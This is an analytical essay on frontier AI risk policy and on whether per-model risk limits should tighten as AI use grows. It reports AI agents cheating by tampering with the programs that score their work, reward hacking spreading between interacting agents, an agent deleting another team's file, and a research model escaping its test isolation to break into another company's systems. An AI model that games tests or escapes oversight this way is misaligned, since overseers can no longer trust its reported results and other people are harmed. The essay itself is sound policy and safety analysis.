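In earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3, released in February (Anthropic, 2026), because the risk to society depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Lundberg and EUROCONTROL also started from the total, but they concluded that each flight had to become safer. They could conclude this because their limits were meant for everyone's flights,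 while Anthropic controls only its own models.

The new policy includes a public list of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these are not hard commitments. A harsher critique, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

Under a marginal-risk clause, a company asks how much risk its model adds to what other models already pose. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and the yearly chance of a certain kind of cyberattack rises from 0.1% to 1%. An attacker needs only one of the models, so the chance would stay at 1% if any one company withdrew its model. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its model adds no risk, although together the ten models made an attack ten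 times as likely.

Google DeepMind considers the extra risk of misuse from releasing its own model likely to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also accept weaker protection against theft of a model if similar models are no better protected. It doesn't list competitors' models among the factors for accepting a release when the risk is that a model escapes human control or speeds up AI research dangerously. That distinction makes sense, because an attacker can switch to another model, but a model that escapes control can do harm regardless of which other models are available.

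Under a clause added in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk (Fortune, 2025). To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is easy if the rival has almost none. The clause may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In that breach, a research model escaped its isolation during a test and broke into another company's systems. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek) reported that OpenAI considered the original framework, mostly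 written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

Anthropic relies more on procedure. If it thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because it adds relatively little to that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in the Risk Report. It must also explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

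Anthropic's commitments can also become stricter depending on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safety. This second commitment does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make the argument. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, so the condition could be hard to meet if one of them caught up.

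### European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate other models, and the number of users is one of its criteria. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000 registered EU business users. Growth in use can therefore bring a model under the stricter rules for systemic-risk models, but further growth doesn't tighten those rules.

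Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. Under its safety chapter, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. It must define measurable capability tiers for each systemic risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It may add probability estimates to the tiers, but the code doesn't set a maximum. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes the number of users, how easily a model can run in parallel, and its interactions with other AI systems.

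OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the European code and California's 2025 law on frontier AI. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control. It then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. It publishes no maximum probability.

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The harms it covers include, in OpenAI's wording, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. This threshold defines how severe an incident must be to count, but doesn't limit how often incidents may happen. Under this wording, a thousand separate incidents that each killed 40 people would cause 40,000 deaths, and none would meet the threshold for deaths.

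New York and Illinois have passed bills that also require risk frameworks, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, according to CPO Magazine. A federal executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government early access to the most capable models. The Information reported in November that the administration would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, but it also wants them to be based on capabilities.

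| Framework | What it limits | Unit | Effect of more users or copies | Effect of more rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability and some kinds of use | Each model; Risk Reports cover the company | Can trigger a usage threshold and raise assessed risk | Can loosen or tighten commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | Each model | One factor in accepting misuse risk | Can loosen the judgement on misuse and security |
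| OpenAI | Capability | Each model | Safeguards change with staff use and public release | Can loosen requirements, with conditions |
| EU code | Capability tiers set by the developer | Each model | Listed as a source of risk | Interactions listed as a source of risk |
| California law | No level of risk; requires a published framework | Each large developer | No automatic change | No automatic change |

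### Proposals for a number

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, argued that companies should first set a risk threshold, which defines how much risk is too much. For example, a company might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They left both numbers open. Companies would use the risk threshold to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those for decisions, because risk estimates are still unreliable. They thought regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds in the long run.

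This approach resembles Lundberg's method, which starts from a tolerable number of deaths and works back to a target engineers can design to. But the limit in the example applies to a single AI system. If the limit were 0.1 percentage points, 20 systems that each added 0.05 points would all pass, and together they would add 1 percentage point.

Others have suggested figures, usually borrowed from older technologies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in 2025 that he wanted AI companies to prove they could cut the yearly risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. That is 100 times stricter than the common target for large releases from new reactors, though losing control of AI could do far more harm. Russell didn't specify whether the figure applied to each company or to all of them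 combined. If ten companies each just met it, the total risk would be about 1 in 10 million a year.

In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced AI, as the physicist Arthur Compton had calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb test would set off a runaway reaction. Compton accepted odds of slightly less than 1 in 3 million for that single test. The same limit would allow a total risk of about 1 in 30,000 if it were applied separately to 100 AI systems.

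None of these proposals lowers the permitted risk as models or users multiply. Russell's yearly figure would do so if it covered the whole industry, because more companies would have to share the same total.

The companies' main objection to precise limits is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety buffer between its tests and a dangerous capability, but dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify one. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes structured, evidence-based arguments about risk as a long-term aim. It predicts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

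Without a number, though, outsiders have little to check a company's decision against. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomed the new lower thresholds but criticised Google DeepMind for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. With a numerical limit, a company could still choose favourable assumptions when calculating the risk, but outsiders could at least dispute them.

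OpenAI has also proposed limits that all developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The limits would restrict how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate. One suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, so this would again be a limit on capability. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be. It wants the limits to change as people become more capable themselves and more confident that AI is safe, which would probably mean loosening them.

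## Should the limit for each AI model tighten as use grows?

Whether a limit on the risk from frontier AI should tighten as activity grows depends on what the limit counts. More users, more hours of work by AI agents and more separate models each multiply a different risk, and some risks hardly grow with use.

### What should count as one unit?

Aviation regulators count flight hours and nuclear regulators count reactor-years. For AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a period of 12 months, which fits companies' planning, though they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. They also point out that the less a limit covers, the stricter it should be. The United States once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches. It then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the previous total of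 90. Similarly, a limit for one AI model is a share of a larger total, and the size of that share depends on the number of models.

A regulator could count training runs, models, copies of a model, agent-hours (one AI agent working for one hour) or single requests. Koessler and colleagues don't choose between these. The pairings in the table are inferences from how each kind of harm would start.

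| Risk | Grows mainly with | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a model to plan an attack | People who want to do harm, and their attempts | Harmful request |
| An agent destroys data or breaks into a system during a task | Work done by agents | Agent-hour |
| Training leaves a model with a dangerous hidden tendency | Separate training runs | Training run |
| Agents pick up bad behaviour from each other | Contact between agents | Group of agents |

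The last column omits "model" because models are harder to count than reactors. The research group Epoch AI counts one model per large training run, so its list leaves out the many variants of Meta's Llama 3.1. But variants can behave differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes three versions of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 from November 2026 alone. One cheated in 8.0% of test runs and another in 18.6%. If these versions came from the same training run, a regulator using Epoch AI's method would count them as one model.

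Requests are easy to count, but they differ greatly. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' safeguards and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, but only about a quarter of them ever succeeded. Skill or persistence must have varied a great deal, so the number of determined experts may matter more for misuse than the number of users.

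### From 0.8% to 8,000

Gray Swan's tests of cheating by AI agents show how a low rate can produce many incidents when use is heavy. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last two columns assume that agents cheat as often in real work as in the tests.

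| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs per million | Rate that keeps the count level if runs grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 | 0.08% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41,000 | 0.41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 | 6.3% |

A regulator could check such a target far more easily than a target for core damage. By the rule of three, 3,750 runs without cheating would show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 0.08%, provided the runs resembled real work and the testers caught every instance of cheating. The second condition is hard to meet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, but treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

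Cheating rarely causes a disaster. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified user reports of various kinds of agent misbehavior. About 79% involved either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. The true share of irreversible or critical cases may be lower, since people are more likely to post about serious failures.

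Minor cheating may still be a warning, according to a quotation in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also began as cheating, when OpenAI's agents looked for the answers to a security test. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that the same cheating rate could do more damage in future, because stronger models may find more harmful cheats that are harder to notice. Total harm could then rise even under a limit that kept the number of cheats level.

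### Fifty models at 1% each

For catastrophes, nobody has a measured rate, so the following figures are invented. Suppose developers release 50 models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe while it is in use. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Each developer might honestly call its own model 99% safe. To hold the chance at 1% for all 50 together, each model would need a limit of

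1 − 0.99^(1/50) ≈ 0.02%

which is 50 times stricter.

However, models may not fail independently. Developers use similar training data and methods, so a flaw in one model may also be in the others. In the next table, part of each model's 1% comes from a flaw that either all 50 models have or none do, and the rest is independent.

| Part of each model's risk that is shared | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Limit per model that keeps this chance at 1% |
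|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 0.02% |
| Half | 23% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.17% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

The expected number of models that fail is 0.5 in every row. When models share flaws, the failures occur in fewer, larger events, as with reactor modules on one site. If one failure would already be as bad as possible, shared flaws make the world safer for a given risk per model. That advantage may disappear if each failure adds more harm, or if people need a sound model to help contain a faulty one.

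There is good evidence that models share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, versus 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

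*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. If catastrophic flaws were as strongly correlated, about 77% of each model's risk would be shared, and the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 50 models would be about 12%.

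That figure is only an illustration. Both studies used models that are now old, and a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from a catastrophic flaw. Some questions may have a tempting wrong answer that would mislead anyone. The findings matter more directly for safeguards that use one AI model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade the answers of less accurate models, it overestimated their accuracy. It often marked a wrong answer correct because it had made the same mistake itself.

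### A million copies of one model

Copies of one model share everything that training put into it. If training has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous tendency, that chance is still 1% with a million copies, because either all of them have the tendency or none do.

More use can still matter if the tendency appears only in rare situations. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has such a flaw, and that a flawed copy has a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe in each agent-hour. The average risk is then 1 in 100 million per agent-hour. The third column of the table is correct, while the second comes from wrongly treating every hour as a separate trial at that average rate.

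| Agent-hours | Chance if each hour were a separate trial | Chance with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1% | 0.63% |
| 100 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | 1% |

At first, the risk grows in proportion to use. It later levels off at 1%, the chance that the model is flawed, because by then a flawed model would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe, and further use of a sound model adds no risk. Tightening the limit per agent-hour beyond that point would achieve little. Developers would reduce the risk more by lowering the 1%, which depends on training and on tests before release.

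The answer is different for accidents that people can recover from. Over 100 million agent-hours, the expected number of harmful events is one, with or without a shared flaw. If there is a shared flaw, there is a 99% chance of no events and a 1% chance of about 100. The expected total keeps rising with use unless someone finds and fixes the flaw, so a rule that keeps this total constant would still have to tighten the limit.

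Developers can make thousands of copies of an AI model for testing, which they can't do with a reactor. In this example, 3 million agent-hours of testing would have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw if it existed, again provided the tests resembled real use.

### A year of growth in AI and 49 years in aviation

World flights took 49 years to quadruple after 1970, while use of Alphabet's AI models through the interface that connects them to other software more than quadrupled in one year. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put that use at 7 billion tokens a minute (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). A year later, after a 40% rise in three months, Rijo (2026) reported nearly 32 billion in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

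The number of models has grown more slowly, at least near the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the number of models using more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run of the time had grown by about 11% a year since 2010, though the trend was weak. For all notable models that it could measure, the figure was 18%. Counts above a fixed threshold rise much faster because training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

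By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by GovAI, gives a range of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. These figures imply growth of roughly 40% to 90% a year, although the two groups may count models slightly differently.

The table applies the formula g/(1 + g) to each growth rate. The last column shows what a limit that starts at 100 would be after three years.

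| What the regulator counts | Growth per year | Yearly cut in the limit | Limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European flights, most likely forecast in 2004 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 90 |
| Models near the largest training run | 11% | 10% | 73 |
| All notable models | 18% | 15% | 61 |
| Users of the Gemini app | 54% | 35% | 27 |
| Models above 10²⁶ calculations | 88% | 47% | 15 |
| Tokens through Alphabet's interface | 357% | 78% | 1 |

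The choice of unit therefore matters far more in AI than in aviation. A regulator who counts frontier models would cut the limit by about a quarter in three years, while one who counts tokens would cut it by 99%. Token counts probably exaggerate the growth in agents' work, because newer models may use more tokens for the same task. The token data also come from only one company, Alphabet.

Even if agents' work grew only as fast as Alphabet's token count, one of the slower rates, replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheats 78 times less often, would offset less than three years of growth. Developers would then need another 78-fold reduction in cheating.

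### Reasons to tighten

A global AI catastrophe would harm people whether or not they used AI, so each person would face the combined risk of all 50 models, not just the risk of the one they chose. Individual risk would therefore rise along with societal risk. In aviation, the main objection to tightening was that traffic growth doesn't make any one flight more dangerous, but that argument doesn't hold for a global AI catastrophe.

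Having many developers makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues describe the harm that AI could do to the public as an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the company causing it. They also worry that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. With a limit based on the total, each company could at least see how small its share has to be.

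Tightening the limit may also be affordable, because a developer pays for much of its safety work once per model. Training a model to cheat less, for example, improves every copy at no extra cost. As with aircraft design, spreading a fixed cost over more use justifies a lower accident rate. But the cost of having humans review risky actions rises with every task. Adding new models also spreads fixed costs less than using one model more, unless developers share their methods.

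Another reason to tighten the limit is that cheating can spread between agents that interact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including kinds of agents that rarely cheated alone.

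Cheating spread even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, with 34% of agents still cheating. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These cheats were ways to pass tests, and nobody knows whether more dangerous behaviour would spread as easily. But the results show that a rate measured on agents working alone can greatly underestimate the rate among agents working together. If more use means more contact between agents, the risk per agent-hour can rise as use grows, just as the collision risk per flight does under the square rule. A limit per agent-hour would then require tests of whole groups, and developers would need to remove cheats from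 shared records as well as reject them.

### Who would measure and divide the total?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against numerical limits is that risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The information needed is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. No one could confirm from experience that models met a limit of 0.02% each, because by the rule of three that would take 15,000 independent models without a catastrophe.

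Strict limits also tempt companies to produce low estimates of risk, and the temptation would grow if the limit fell every year. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge how much a model helps with the idea, another with obtaining the material and a third with releasing it. This would make the final figure harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

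The starting limit is also uncertain. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite acceptable risk levels in other industries that range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. These differ by a factor of 100,000, and AI use growing at the pace of Alphabet's tokens would take more than seven years to increase that much. Precise yearly cuts to the limit mean little until regulators agree on where to start.

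Even with a sound estimate, someone would have to divide the total allowed risk among the models. European ministers could set a target for the airspace their countries controlled, but no authority controls every AI developer. Suppose the developers of 25 of the 50 models meet the limit of 0.02% and the other 25 stay at 1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would still be 23%, more than half the original risk, and the developers who met the limit would bear the whole burden of reducing it.

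Any way of dividing the total has a problem. If each model got an equal share, a company could claim more by releasing more versions. If shares were based on use, the largest companies would get the most, and a newcomer with few users would get almost nothing. A limit that tightened each year would also require newcomers to prove more than established companies did when they started. This is less unfair than in nuclear power if developers replace their models every year or two and the new limit applies to everyone, but established companies could still spread the cost of proof over far more customers.

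Tighter limits could also take useful tools away from defenders. Koessler and colleagues note that a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop poisons. Similarly, a model that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and the people who repair it. If safeguards refuse more of these requests, the people repairing software lose help too. Wide use could lower the risk of each attack if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Better defences reduce expected harm, so a limit on expected harm would account for them, but a limit on capabilities or on the number of answered requests would not. However, defenders' use of AI offers less protection if the danger comes from a flaw in the models they rely on.

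### A catastrophe that can happen only once

A limit on accidents per year makes sense only if people can carry on after an accident. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and airlines keep flying. If an AI catastrophe killed most people or permanently ended human control, nobody could learn from it and do better, so the risk that matters is the chance that it ever happens.

If the total yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe keeps growing toward certainty. At 1% a year, it reaches 39% after 50 years, by the same calculation as for the 50 models, and 63% after a century. To limit this chance, the total yearly risk has to keep falling. If it starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over all future time is about 10%.

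This extra requirement matters most when growth is slow. If the number of frontier models grows by 11% a year, the limit for each model has to fall by 19% a year instead of 10%. If use grows as fast as Alphabet's token count, the limit per unit of use has to fall by 80% a year instead of 78%.

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for harm that is more severe or irreversible, but don't say how large. One way to set it would be to cap the total chance of catastrophe from all the models anyone will ever train. With a cap of 1%, each model could have about a 0.03% chance if there were 30 models, but only 0.005% if there were 200. The regulator would have to know the final number of models before approving the first, because if the first 30 were each allowed 0.03%, nothing would be left for the other 170. Once those 30 had been retired without a disaster, they would pose no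 further risk, and regulators would be tempted to allow another 1% for the next group. If they allowed 1% for each of 50 groups, the total chance of catastrophe would again be 39%.
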